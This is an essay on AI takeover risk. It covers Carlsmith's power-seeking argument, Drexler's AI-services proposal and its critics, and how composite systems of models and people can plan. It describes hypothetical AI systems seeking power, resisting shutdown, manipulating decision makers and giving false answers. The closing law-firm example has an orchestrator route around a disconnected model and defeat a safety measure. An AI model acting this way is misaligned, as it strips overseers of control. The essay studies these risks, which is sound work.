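# Dangerous capabilities assembled from several AI systems and people

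## What is the capability bundle, and why does it matter where its parts are?

There are several arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The possible causes include misuse, in which people deliberately use AI systems to do harm, and people losing control of the AI systems they run. Much of the writing on loss of control concerns power-seeking, in which an AI system with a faulty objective gathers money, computing power or influence to further that objective, and resists when people try to take them back.

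The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided this argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with certain properties, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, that this will permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith first estimated a probability of about 5 per cent that all six premises hold, and called that estimate highly unstable. In May 2022 he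 raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The "certain properties" in the first premise are advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith calls a system with all three an APS system.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business or military strategy. This is a lower bar than human-level ability at everything, and he says he errs on the side of including weaker systems.

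Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of an objective, using a model of the world. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Under this definition, a system can use any algorithm, so long as its behaviour is close enough to this pattern for observers to predict it by treating the system as a planner. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it does so to promote an objective of its own.

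A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its planning. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game of Go.

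The argument depends on all three together because seeking power makes sense only for something that plans and understands what power does. Power-seeking then threatens humanity only if the system is good enough at something important to succeed.

Carlsmith gives an example of misaligned behaviour that does not involve power-seeking. An AI system runs the electricity grid for two towns, and a fault in its objectives makes it send electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This may do serious harm, but the system does not break into other computers to serve its favoured town better or resist the engineers who come to disconnect it. It does harm only through the control it already had. Carlsmith treats the step from faulty objectives to power-seeking, known as instrumental convergence, as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. For example, a grid system might plan with full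 strategic awareness and still never consider seizing anything.

The properties overlap somewhat. Strategy is on his list of power-granting tasks, and it is hard to see how a system could beat the best human strategists without a fair understanding of what power does. A system whose advanced capability is in chemistry, for example, could more easily lack that understanding.

Later accounts add a requirement about time. In 2021, Carlsmith counted systems that plan only while working on a task, and he did not require long-term objectives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists as a precondition that some AI systems pursue goals consistently over long periods. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith added two conditions. The system has to stick to its plan instead of abandoning it for other priorities, and it has to care about outcomes far enough ahead that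 it could gain power and then use it. An AI system that must finish a coding task in ten minutes might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time to do so.

The capability bundle is the set of abilities that must be present together for the argument for catastrophe to hold. It consists of the three APS properties and a persistent objective, which is a goal that keeps guiding work after any single run, model or person is no longer involved.

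Policy researchers also reason with bundles. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act names four systemic risks without tying them to particular capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks can support compliance with the Act, supplies its own mapping. It assigns loss of control to a cluster of capabilities, and it describes knowledge useful for cyberattacks as becoming actively dangerous once a model can also operate computer systems and tends to disregard rules. The mapping is based on judgement, not measurement, but it too treats the combination as more important than any item in it.

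Carlsmith himself gives reasons to think nobody will build the combination. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require plans or a view of world affairs. Specialisation has benefits in AI, as it does in factories, and a specialised system may have little need for plans or broad knowledge of the world. Developers who take the risk seriously also have a reason to leave the dangerous properties out. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, has long pictured advanced AI as a collection of bounded services, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he calls AI "a resource, not a thing". If useful AI does come as parts that each lack a property, such as research models that stop after printing an answer and planners that handle only delivery routes, there may be no APS systems for the argument to describe. Carlsmith grants that he would be substantially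 comforted to learn that APS systems have no special usefulness.

Carlsmith does not expect to learn it. Planning and a broad understanding of circumstances help with many tasks that people want done, and this is his main reason for expecting APS systems. The objection has also become weaker since he wrote. In 2021 he thought existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By February 2025 he thought existing AI agents already planned, acted on their plans and aimed at outcomes, at least in weak forms. The objection is stronger when applied to persistence. He sees no strong commercial case for AI systems that optimise over unlimited time, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile, though managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow for five years would be exceptions.

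The objection has a gap, though, because a whole system could have every property even if no single part does. Carlsmith's definitions allow for this. A system with advanced capability, he wrote, can "consist of many smaller systems interacting", provided that together they automate the task more or less fully. He also left open the possibility that a planner could be made up of interacting parts that do not plan. He repeated the point in 2025, writing that when modular AI parts make up an agent, his discussion applies to the agent as a whole. These are decisions about what to count, and they do not show that parts will combine in the dangerous way.

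Much of safety practice depends on whether one model must hold the whole bundle or whether it is enough that the parts work together. If one model must hold it, testers can examine models one at a time, and developers can prevent the danger by withholding a single property from each. If joint work is enough, every model could pass its test while the connected models still have the full bundle. But Carlsmith observes that each prerequisite for power-seeking is also a point at which people can intervene. Some of those points are easy to reach in a divided system, since deleting a file of stored notes, for example, takes less effort than retraining a model.

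### Models, scaffolds and systems

Writers on AI often use "model" and "system" interchangeably, which makes it hard to ask where the parts of the capability bundle are. An office that automates its purchasing shows the difference.

A model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs, not including the software around it. The office uses a language model, which receives text, such as a stock list and some price sheets, and returns text, such as a recommendation to buy forty boxes of paper from the cheapest supplier. On its own, the model cannot place the order, and the next time it runs it will have no record of the exchange unless something supplies one.

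The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and instructions. In this office, it runs every morning and passes the model the current stock list and notes from earlier days. When the model's reply contains an order, the scaffold submits it on the supplier's website.

An AI system is one or more models together with their scaffold, tools and permissions, as run. Permissions belong in the definition because they change what the same software can do. If a system can spend at most £200, a bad recommendation wastes little money, but the same system could empty the company's main account if it had access to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI might lead to catastrophe, argues more generally that broad access and weak oversight can give even a limited model substantial influence.

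Suppose the firm then adds a second model that checks invoices for fraud, and a clerk who approves large orders. The firm now has a composite system, meaning several models, scaffolds or people that together produce a result. Each model, program or person that does part of the work is a component.

The office also has a persistent objective, though it may be hard to find. It is an instruction in the scaffold's settings to keep the storeroom full at the lowest cost. The model starts afresh every morning, the firm may replace it with a newer one, and the clerk may resign, but purchases will still follow that instruction because it remains in the settings.

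Faults can also lie outside the model. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, groups risks by the element of the system in which they arise. One of its memory risks is that an agent relies on compromised records and keeps behaving unsafely across interactions. In the purchasing office, a false note that one supplier is always cheapest would misdirect orders every day, and examining the model alone would not reveal the problem.

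### Four ways to assemble a bundle

The simplest arrangement is a scaffold around one model, as in the office before the firm enlarged it. The model works out the next step, and the scaffold keeps the work going from one call to the next.

A firm can also run many copies of one model at once. The office might give each supplier its own copy and use another as the orchestrator, the component that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Copies add working hours and allow work in parallel, but they are likely to share blind spots because they have the same training.

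Different models can divide the work by skill. One forecasts demand, another negotiates prices, and a third decides what to ask of each. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's*, compares this arrangement to a corporation. Microsoft may have goals and take actions, but it contains many entities with different jobs and goals. The author disclaims expertise in machine learning and offers this as a possibility, not a forecast backed by data.

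In the last arrangement, people work with models. For example, a purchasing manager decides which suppliers to drop and when to press for a discount, while models draft the letters and compare the bids.

The table shows where three parts of the bundle would typically come from in each case. It omits advanced capability because that comes mainly from the models in all four cases, although people may add skills the models lack.

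| Arrangement | Planning | Situational knowledge | Persistent objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold around one model | The model, which the scaffold calls step by step | The model's training, plus what tools and stored notes bring in | Instructions that the scaffold repeats at every run |
| Many copies of one model | An orchestrating copy, or the copies jointly through messages | Training common to all copies, plus what each one reports | A shared task list or message store |
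| Different models | The model that serves as orchestrator | Whichever models have broad knowledge or access to current information | The orchestrator's standing instructions or shared records |
| People with models | The people, with models drafting options | The people's experience, plus the models' research | The people, or the standing aims of their organisation |

"Situational knowledge" in the table is broader than strategic awareness. A purchasing system needs to know about prices and delivery times, but that knowledge doesn't include what control over people would bring. For the full bundle, some component has to supply strategic awareness, the more dangerous kind of knowledge, and the planning has to use it. A model that could describe exactly how a company loses control of its accounts adds nothing to the bundle if no plan uses the description. The properties in the other columns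 must also be connected, so four components that each have one property don't form a bundle just by being in the same building. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the kind of connection needed: retrieved information supports a plan, memory preserves earlier results, and execution carries out a proposed step outside the computer. It also warns that such connections do not by themselves establish an existential outcome.

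Actual deployments can combine features of several rows. The enlarged purchasing office has a scaffold, two models and a clerk, and the row that fits it best depends on who makes the decisions. The planning comes from the software if the clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, but from the clerk if he or she sets the purchasing strategy each week.

Carlsmith counts nations, corporations and other bodies made up mainly of human agents as "human", though he adds that this need not mean they are harmless. In a 2025 footnote he kept the same boundary, saying that he does not call an agent an AI agent if significant parts of it are humans. An office in which a manager plans and models do the rest therefore falls outside his argument by definition, however capable the models are and whatever the manager wants from them.

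## Why did Eric Drexler expect AI services to be safer than a single agent?

Holden Karnofsky proposed an earlier version of Drexler's idea, in which AI does the thinking and people make the decisions. He called it tool AI. Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI far more capable than the best humans. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it or ask for another. Karnofsky saw no reason why much more advanced software could not work the same way.

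The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even software that only displays its answers would have to search through a vast number of possible solutions to hard problems. He argued that the search might return a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, and that people might carry it out without noticing. If the search were powerful enough, the software might also start to plan its own work, and a good plan for finding an answer could include acquiring more computers.

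Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that a superintelligent agent with open-ended goals would be dangerous, but doubted that anyone needed to build one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence is a growing collection of services and agents are optional products. The report is about 210 pages long and grew out of documents he circulated from 2016 to 2018, so its sections overlap and readers have to piece the argument together.

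### From automated research to general services

Drexler's argument begins with how AI improves. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers commonly pictured a single system that rewrites itself. Drexler points out that AI research is already a collection of separate technical jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them requires competence at everything. He reasons that if progress in AI lets people automate every human task, a piece at a time, then it also lets them automate the parts of AI research that people still do, and each gain can speed up the next.

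Drexler could already cite automated searches that had found better network designs and training algorithms, though he acknowledged that people still had to define what the search covered. Research services produce better components, and developers use them to build the next research services, so no system has to modify itself.

In Drexler's scheme, a service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. His favourite example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, but its task would still be to turn one text into another and stop. Training that rewards both quality and economy would push it to spend all its computation on the translation, since anything else would take time and earn no reward. Drexler therefore treats strong optimisation as a constraint on what a system does, whereas others had seen it as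 the source of danger. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, compared this to how engineers optimise a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, without producing a "generally capable vehicle".

A service also does not need to learn while it works. Drexler thinks that definitions of superintelligence conflate learning quickly, as an intelligent child does, with performing well, as an expert does. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Similarly, a released version of an AI system can stay fixed while a separate development process gathers experience from many copies, trains a new version and tests it before release.

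Drexler argued that fixed and bounded services can add up to general intelligence, even if each is narrow, because developing a new service is itself a task that services can do. If nobody has a service for reading medieval tax records, a client can ask for one, and development services can train it or assemble it from existing parts. In a 2018 talk, again titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent.

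Drexler accepted agents in general but wanted to avoid those with open-ended goals. He counted self-driving cars as agents, since they plan and act, and told the audience that "agents are great. The question is what kind and for what scope." Bostrom himself had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and Drexler observes that this includes goals that expire in a few seconds. Gathering money or resisting shutdown would only slow down a system that has to finish translating a page. He adds, however, that such aims may well be "hotly pursued by human organizations (or AI agents)" that use the services, so in his picture the persistent goals belong to the users.

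### Cancer research as a set of services

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had used curing cancer as an example of how a broad goal can go wrong. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the land with robotic laboratories and kidnap people for experiments, because nothing in the goal rules these out. Drexler replied that developers would have no reason to assign all of cancer research to one system as a single task. People already divide the work among laboratory scientists, project managers, reviewers, physicians, regulators and many others, and AI could take over or support these jobs separately.

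The table applies Drexler's division of roles to a hypothetical research institute that wants a drug for one kind of tumour, with details added for illustration.

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Several design services | Suggest candidate drugs and trial plans, with the expected costs, benefits and risks of each |
| Assess | Rival services that look for faults, and a model that predicts what people would object to | Reject weak or harmful plans and flag doubtful ones |
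| Decide | The institute's managers, its funders and the regulators, then physicians and patients in the clinic | Choose a plan, change it or ask for more |
| Act | Laboratory services and clinical staff | Carry out the approved work within its budget and report the results |

A plan that involved kidnapping would have to get past the critics, the model of human disapproval and the regulators, and even then the laboratory service could not carry it out. This assumes that the critics do not collude with the proposers, but Drexler thinks developers can prevent such collusion without much trouble.

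He also considers whether the design services would manipulate the managers, which depends on how developers score advice. Let V be the value of a plan if the institute adopts it and p the probability that it does, and assume a rejected plan is worth nothing. If training rewards the overall result, the score is p × V, and a service can raise it by making the plan sound better than it is. With V at 10, a flattering presentation that raises p from 0.4 to 0.9 raises the score from 4 to 9. If training instead rewards the result on condition that the institute adopts the plan, the score is V, which stays at 10 however the service presents the plan, so the service gains nothing from manipulation.

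This removes one motive for deception, but V can still be wrong. A service may overrate a drug because of an error about the tumour. It may also achieve a high V in a way nobody wanted, which was Bostrom's first worry about tools. Drexler relies on the quality of the options and of the assessment to prevent such failures. He also warns that when vendors compete for customers, the advice that sells best may be the most seductive.

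People must also be able to make the choice at the third step in practice. Drexler concedes that they are too slow for missile guidance or high-frequency trading, and expects them to hand such "tactical" decisions to machines. Strategic decisions leave more time. The United States planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for a very fast response. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also offer people several excellent options, so Drexler sees little advantage in letting it decide. He also expects senior people to hold on to their authority.

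The institute and its services together could still have every capability in the bundle. The design services plan, one service may contain a lot of knowledge about how institutions gain and keep influence, and the institute still aims to treat the tumour after every service has finished. Drexler's case for safety depends on who controls the connections between the services.

Drexler argues that AI services could together do whatever a general agent could, that they will exist before such agents do, and that they are easier to keep safe. One of these claims could be true while another is false.

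### Could services do everything an agent could?

If AI can automate every task, it can automate AI research, but it does not follow that separate services will do the automating, since one large system might do all of it. Drexler bases the division into services on experience with software and human organisations, where people build complex services by coordinating simpler ones. That experience is extensive, but it comes from systems that people had to be able to understand.

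The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) objected in *Comments on CAIS* that many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. To write that essay, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing. Ngo allowed that a general AI might have modules, but he doubted that modules with roles people can specify, or even comprehend, would compete with modules whose roles emerge in training. If services did not need to have roles people can specify or comprehend, he added, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

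Shah agreed, writing that structured systems tend to come first because they need less computing power, but that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had then overtaken them. Drexler replied by email that the efficiency of a unified agent is an illusion. He argued that an agent looks simple because its mechanisms are hidden, but it still needs mechanisms for tasks such as translation and chemistry.

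This answer addresses the charge of needless complexity better than it addresses Ngo's objection. Two systems can contain the same functions and still differ in how much is lost when one function passes its results to another. But a collection of services that loses something at every handover might still be able to do everything, only more slowly or at greater expense. Ngo's objection therefore weakens the prediction that developers will prefer services more than it weakens the claim that services are sufficient. Whether competition would push developers to merge the services is a separate question.

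The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of the report (2019), raised a related doubt about tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle such tasks with common sense drawn from thousands of other domains. Drexler accepts that some services will need broad models of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, but he maintains that they need not be agents. Alexander noted that natural intelligences constantly decide what to look at, what to read and whom to ask, and he was unsure whether an AI system could always do without that kind of agency.

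### Would services come first?

When the report appeared, the market fit Drexler's view. Companies were selling translation, image recognition and search, and nobody was selling a general agent. Ngo rejected much of the rest of Drexler's argument, but found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything.

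Drexler's argument also needs a delay between the arrival of superintelligent services and the arrival of a dangerous agent. He argues that people could use the services to prepare defences, so that an agent built later would face stronger opponents, but those defences take time to build. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, asked under Shah's summary where that time would come from. He argued that as soon as the services existed, somebody could join a plan maker to a plan executor and connect both to the internet, where they could call on any other service they needed. Dai found arguments in the report that agents would not arrive before comprehensive services, but almost none that they would arrive noticeably later.

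Shah offered two answers on Drexler's behalf. The first was that existing training methods produced systems with bounded time horizons, and it was unclear how to use those methods to produce anything else. Shah also thought that Drexler would not count Dai's assembly as an AGI agent, because Drexler reserved that term for a single opaque system trained as a whole to pursue one long-term goal. In Dai's assembly, people could at least read the plan before it ran. When pressed, Shah agreed that this was a crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

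The difference in terminology changes the conclusion. Under Carlsmith's definitions, which count interacting parts as one system, Dai's assembly could be an APS system. Even if opaque, unitary agents come late, as forecast, somebody could still put together an agent from services in an afternoon.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, saw another gap in the plan's assumption that fairly responsible organisations will have comprehensive services before anybody else has something equally powerful. He considered this plausible but one of the weakest parts of the analysis. He imagined combining a robot car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover, and could find no danger in the result. But he wrote in the discussion of Shah's summary that he would have preferred something more convincing than a few minutes spent looking for risks.

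### Would services be easier to keep safe?

This point had the least evidence behind it in 2019. Translators and image classifiers had never tried to seize anything, but they were not superintelligent, and the report gives arguments about larger collections of services without any experiments on them. Some of those arguments are sound as far as they go. If services communicate only through limited channels, people can monitor what passes between them, even when they cannot see how each service works inside. Game theory also shows that a group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, since its members may compete or obstruct each other. But such a group may still act as one agent, and Drexler says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

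Shah thought that separating learning from performance missed the case people feared most, in which a system learns or plans while it is running. Even after training ends, a system with external memory can carry information and plans from one moment to the next. For Drexler's product to be fixed, its memory must therefore be fixed as well as its trained network.

Dai's example was a plan maker asked to cure cancer, which counts as a service because it runs for a limited time and returns a document. He asked what would stop the document from describing a plan that kills everyone and deceives whoever might object. Shah partly conceded the point, saying that the service itself would not aim to gain power but its plan could include gaining power as a step. He felt this was easier to deal with, because people can inspect a plan and ask for one that respects the spirit of the request, though he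 admitted he could not say exactly why.

McCluskey replied that Drexler considers "cure cancer" too broad a task to be safe, and wants people to divide it into smaller tasks first, with help from AI. After rereading the report, McCluskey thought Drexler's position was more complicated, because senior decision makers would have services that could plan for dangerously broad goals, and would presumably restrict access to them. Drexler did not specify what safeguards those services would have. In his own review, McCluskey guessed that checking the smaller tasks would delay a cure by between hours and months, and he expected most people to accept that delay.

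Ngo saw the danger in the component that combines the others. An overseer that assembles services for arbitrary new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complex plans for as long as they took. That makes it hard to keep bounded, and if it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of how well divided systems perform. Ngo's general objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

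Ngo and Drexler still agreed on some points. Ngo thought CAIS significantly less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe. Drexler agreed with him that it would be dangerous to remove people from a company's decisions and give a consolidated system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value, and considered this threat model more relevant than others. McCluskey was about 50 per cent confident that services and ordinary vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe. Drexler later pointed out that he had never offered CAIS as a way to align AI with human aims. In his report, he warned that services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen criminals and hostile states, and make products more addictive.

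Dai thought that even this list misidentified the problem. Asking what people might choose to do with AI treats their judgement as fixed, but rapid change could make it worse. Shah suggested services that warn people about disruptive technologies and about their own blind spots. Dai answered that such services would need broad understanding and might arrive only after simpler services had already caused the disruption.

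### Open agency and language models

A month after the report, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler had expected developers to build specialised systems for specialised services. Language model developers instead train one network on an enormous range of text, and it can then translate, summarise, write software and answer medical questions.

In February 2023 he proposed a version of his scheme that suits such models and called it open agency. "Agency" means an organisation with divided duties, as in "government agency", and "open" means that people can see how the parts work together. Generative models produce a variety of proposals, other models criticise the proposals to help people choose, and agents with limited tasks carry out the chosen work under budgets and schedules. The roles are close to those in the cancer example, but no component needs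 to have narrow knowledge, because developers can fit a general model to a role through further training, instructions and limits on its memory.

When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, but he conceded several points. He had argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services. Language models weakened that argument considerably, though in his view not decisively, by showing that one system can have a wide range of abilities. He now thought that general agents could be built more directly than he had expected, and that people would likely develop them even though services made them less valuable. He also found it worrying that a model able to play many human characters could play a power-seeking one if somebody asked it to. He still thought nobody had argued persuasively that a powerful unitary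 agent would be more valuable or safer.

Drexler's forecast of separately trained narrow services was wrong, but his forecast of how developers would organise their products was more accurate. A coding product may call a model once to draft a plan and again to write each piece, use ordinary software to run the tests, and give the result to another model for review. This is much like the design service Drexler described in 2019, which repeatedly generated and tested proposals. In his design, however, people also chose among the proposals. If the model that drafts the plan also approves it and carries it out, the product still divides the work into steps but lacks the separation of authority he described.

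Drexler's predicted order of events has held up less well. The weak agents that Carlsmith already saw in early 2025 arrived before anybody had a comprehensive set of superhuman services, let alone superhuman security services with years of preparation behind them. These agents were not the open-ended optimisers Drexler had in mind, so they do not refute his prediction about those, but their early arrival means people cannot count on having the defences first.

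General models also change what limits a service. A model trained only to translate could not run a hacking campaign, whatever its operator told it, because it lacked the skill. A general model working as a translator may have that skill, and its further training, instructions, permissions and memory limits keep it to its task. Drexler's review emphasizes how easily developers can adapt such a model to a role. An operator can remove some of those limits just as easily, by editing a paragraph of instructions or granting access to another tool.

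## Can parts that do not plan make up a system that does?

Wei Dai worried that somebody could join a plan maker to a plan executor and get an agent. Carlsmith describes such an assembly in more detail, in a toy example he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. A company uses several systems to automate its chief executive's long-term strategic planning. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems.

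None of these systems has to have the goal of legally raising the company's earnings. The plan generator produces text or data that scores well, and Carlsmith does not count generating a plan as agentic planning. But together the systems make and carry out plans to raise earnings, using a model of how the world works, so he counts the combination as a strategically aware planner.

### Where the objective comes from

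Suppose the company runs a chain of bakeries and the generator has produced four plans. The figures below are invented.

| Plan | Predicted change in earnings over 20 years | Predicted share of judges who would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Open four new shops | +£2m | 98% |
| Buy the region's only flour mill | +£6m | 91% |
| Falsify time sheets to underpay staff | +£9m | 4% |
| Repaint every shop | −£1m | 99% |

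The software that connects the systems discards any plan with predicted approval below 90 per cent. It then ranks the remaining plans by predicted earnings and passes the top one to the system that assigns tasks, and the company buys the mill.

The objective comes from ranking the plans by forecast earnings. Before the ranking, the earnings figure is only a forecast, and the predictor would give the same one to a competitor or a tax inspector. If a programmer reversed the ranking, so that the company chose the plan with the lowest forecast earnings, it would repaint its shops at a loss of £1m, even though none of the four systems had changed. If the programmer ranked plans by a forecast of bread quality, the company would work towards better bread.

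Without the ranking, the system would still act, but it would no longer pursue earnings. The software might take the first plan that passed the legal check, so the outcome would depend on the order in which the generator listed the plans. If the legal check were removed instead, the company would still pursue earnings, but it would falsify the time sheets because that plan has the highest figure.

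If the company removes the system that assigns tasks, the output is a document recommending the purchase of the mill. The selection still favours earnings, but somebody else has to act on the recommendation. A manager who reads such documents and often rejects them influences what the company does. If the manager approves everything, Carlsmith thinks it may not matter whether a person or an AI system does that part of the job.

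The objective would be harder to remove if the developers had trained the generator on the earnings predictor's scores. After enough training, the generator might produce high-earning plans without the predictor, so deleting the ranking would change little. A generator that did this very well might also have learned to plan internally. If so, the system would no longer be an example of a planner made of parts that do not plan. The example is clearest when the generator proposes many plans without regard to earnings and ordinary software that people can read selects among them.

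Strategic awareness comes mostly from the earnings predictor. To forecast the effect of buying the mill, it has to represent what happens when one bakery controls the flour its competitors need. The predictor doesn't act on that knowledge, but its forecasts affect how plans are ranked. Plans to gain control over other businesses will therefore rank highly whenever control is profitable and the judges are likely to approve, even if nobody tells the system to seek control.

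The designers of the automated chief executive wanted a planner and built one from modules, so Carlsmith stresses that its planning is not "emergent" in the sense of being accidental. He treats accidental agency separately, as one of several ways planning might arise as a by-product of sophistication, and says only that modules interacting in complex and unanticipated ways could produce it. The example therefore shows that a planner can consist of parts that do not plan, but it gives no reason to think that any large collection of services will turn into one.

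He is also cautious about which jobs need a planner. In 2021 he found it unclear whether the AI systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned, though people might once have assumed that these tasks required high-level planning. He thinks such inferences from human methods have quite a poor record. Some of a chief executive's work might likewise need less planning than it seems to.

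### Groups as agents

Philosophers had already asked a similar question about organisations. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that some companies, churches and states are agents in their own right, distinct from their members. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the comparison to AI, suggesting that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. He observes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have usually paid more attention to how the agents interact than to whether the whole system becomes an agent.

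List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. In the bakery company, the predictors represent how things are, the ranking supplies the goal, and the systems that receive the tasks act. The whole can meet all three conditions even if no single part does.

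List treats a group as an agent only when observers cannot explain what it does without attributing goals to it. Workers on strike and villagers who jointly maintain a public good coordinate their actions, but List still regards the individuals as the agents. By contrast, economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as a single profit maximiser, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if the best available explanation requires a property, that is a provisional reason to believe the property is real. A group can meet this standard even if its members disagree bitterly about its direction.

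Voting gives one reason to think that a group's views are distinct from its members' views. Suppose a three-member committee will release a product only if the product is both safe and legal, and the members judge as follows.

| Member | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, the majority views are not, because most members think the product is safe and most think it is legal, but most reject the release that follows from those two views. To be consistent, the committee needs a procedure that can depart from the majority on at least one question. It could vote on safety and legality, derive the decision from the results, and release the product against the wishes of B and C. Or it could vote directly on the release and reject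 it, but then it would have to give up the majority view on safety or on legality.

Adding a third condition can lead the committee to a decision that every member opposes. Suppose the product must also be profitable. A now thinks it will lose money, B still thinks it is illegal and C still thinks it is unsafe, but each thinks it meets the other two conditions. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a committee that votes on the conditions releases a product that all three members would have rejected. List notes that, in extreme cases, no member shares a view that the group holds.

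The arithmetic is the same if A, B and C are AI models that check products before release. Whether this product gets through depends on a few lines of software that count the models' votes. A developer who tested each model separately would find that all three blocked the product, and would reasonably conclude that it could not be released, even if the software would let it through.

Some philosophers think that treating groups as agents hides what their members are doing. In the two-condition example, suppose B wants to stop the release and knows that the committee will derive its decision from the votes on safety and legality. B can then vote that the product is unsafe while believing that it is safe. The committee finds the product unsafe by two votes to one and rejects it. An observer who treats the committee as one mind will conclude that it believes the product is unsafe, and will miss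 B's tactical vote. A checking model might learn to give false answers in the same way if its training rewarded it for the final decision instead of for accurate answers.

An agent needs reasonably consistent views, and the voting example shows that a group cannot always get them by taking a majority vote on each question. The example does not show that every committee is an agent, because a committee that meets once, follows a consistent procedure and disbands still has no goal that it goes on to pursue.

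### Three tests

Carlsmith does not assume it will be easy to tell whether a system plans. Someone could look for evidence that a composite system does by checking whether a single objective predicts its behavior, whether it works around a failed part, and whether the objective stays the same when people replace its parts.

The prediction test is close to a proposal by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an intentional agent if treating it as one helps people predict it. This works for a person but not for a volcano. List regards such success as good evidence of agency, but not as what agency consists of.

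A law firm might handle letters in foreign languages with a fixed pipeline or an orchestrated team. In the pipeline, one model transcribes each scanned letter, another translates it, a third summarises the translation, and a program files the summary. In the team, a model has instructions to make sure the lawyers know what is in each letter by the end of the day. It can call the same models, use other software and message staff.

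When a letter arrives in a language the translation model handles badly, the pipeline files a bad summary. An observer could predict this from the sequence of steps, but would expect something better if they assumed the pipeline aimed to inform the lawyers. The sequence is less useful for predicting what the team will do, because the orchestrator chooses the steps for each letter. An observer could better predict the team's behavior from its objective, and would expect it to look for another translator or warn the lawyers about the quality.

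If the translation model goes offline, the pipeline stops. A programmer could add a rule that switches to a backup, but it would cover only the failure they foresaw. The orchestrator might find a different model, translate the letter itself or ask a bilingual clerk, even if nobody had planned for the outage.

The ability to work around failures is useful in business, but it also makes a system harder to stop. Suppose the firm's security staff disconnect the translation model because it is leaking confidential letters. If the orchestrator receives only an error message, it cannot distinguish this from an ordinary fault, and it may send the letters to an outside service, defeating a safety measure without any aim of resisting people.

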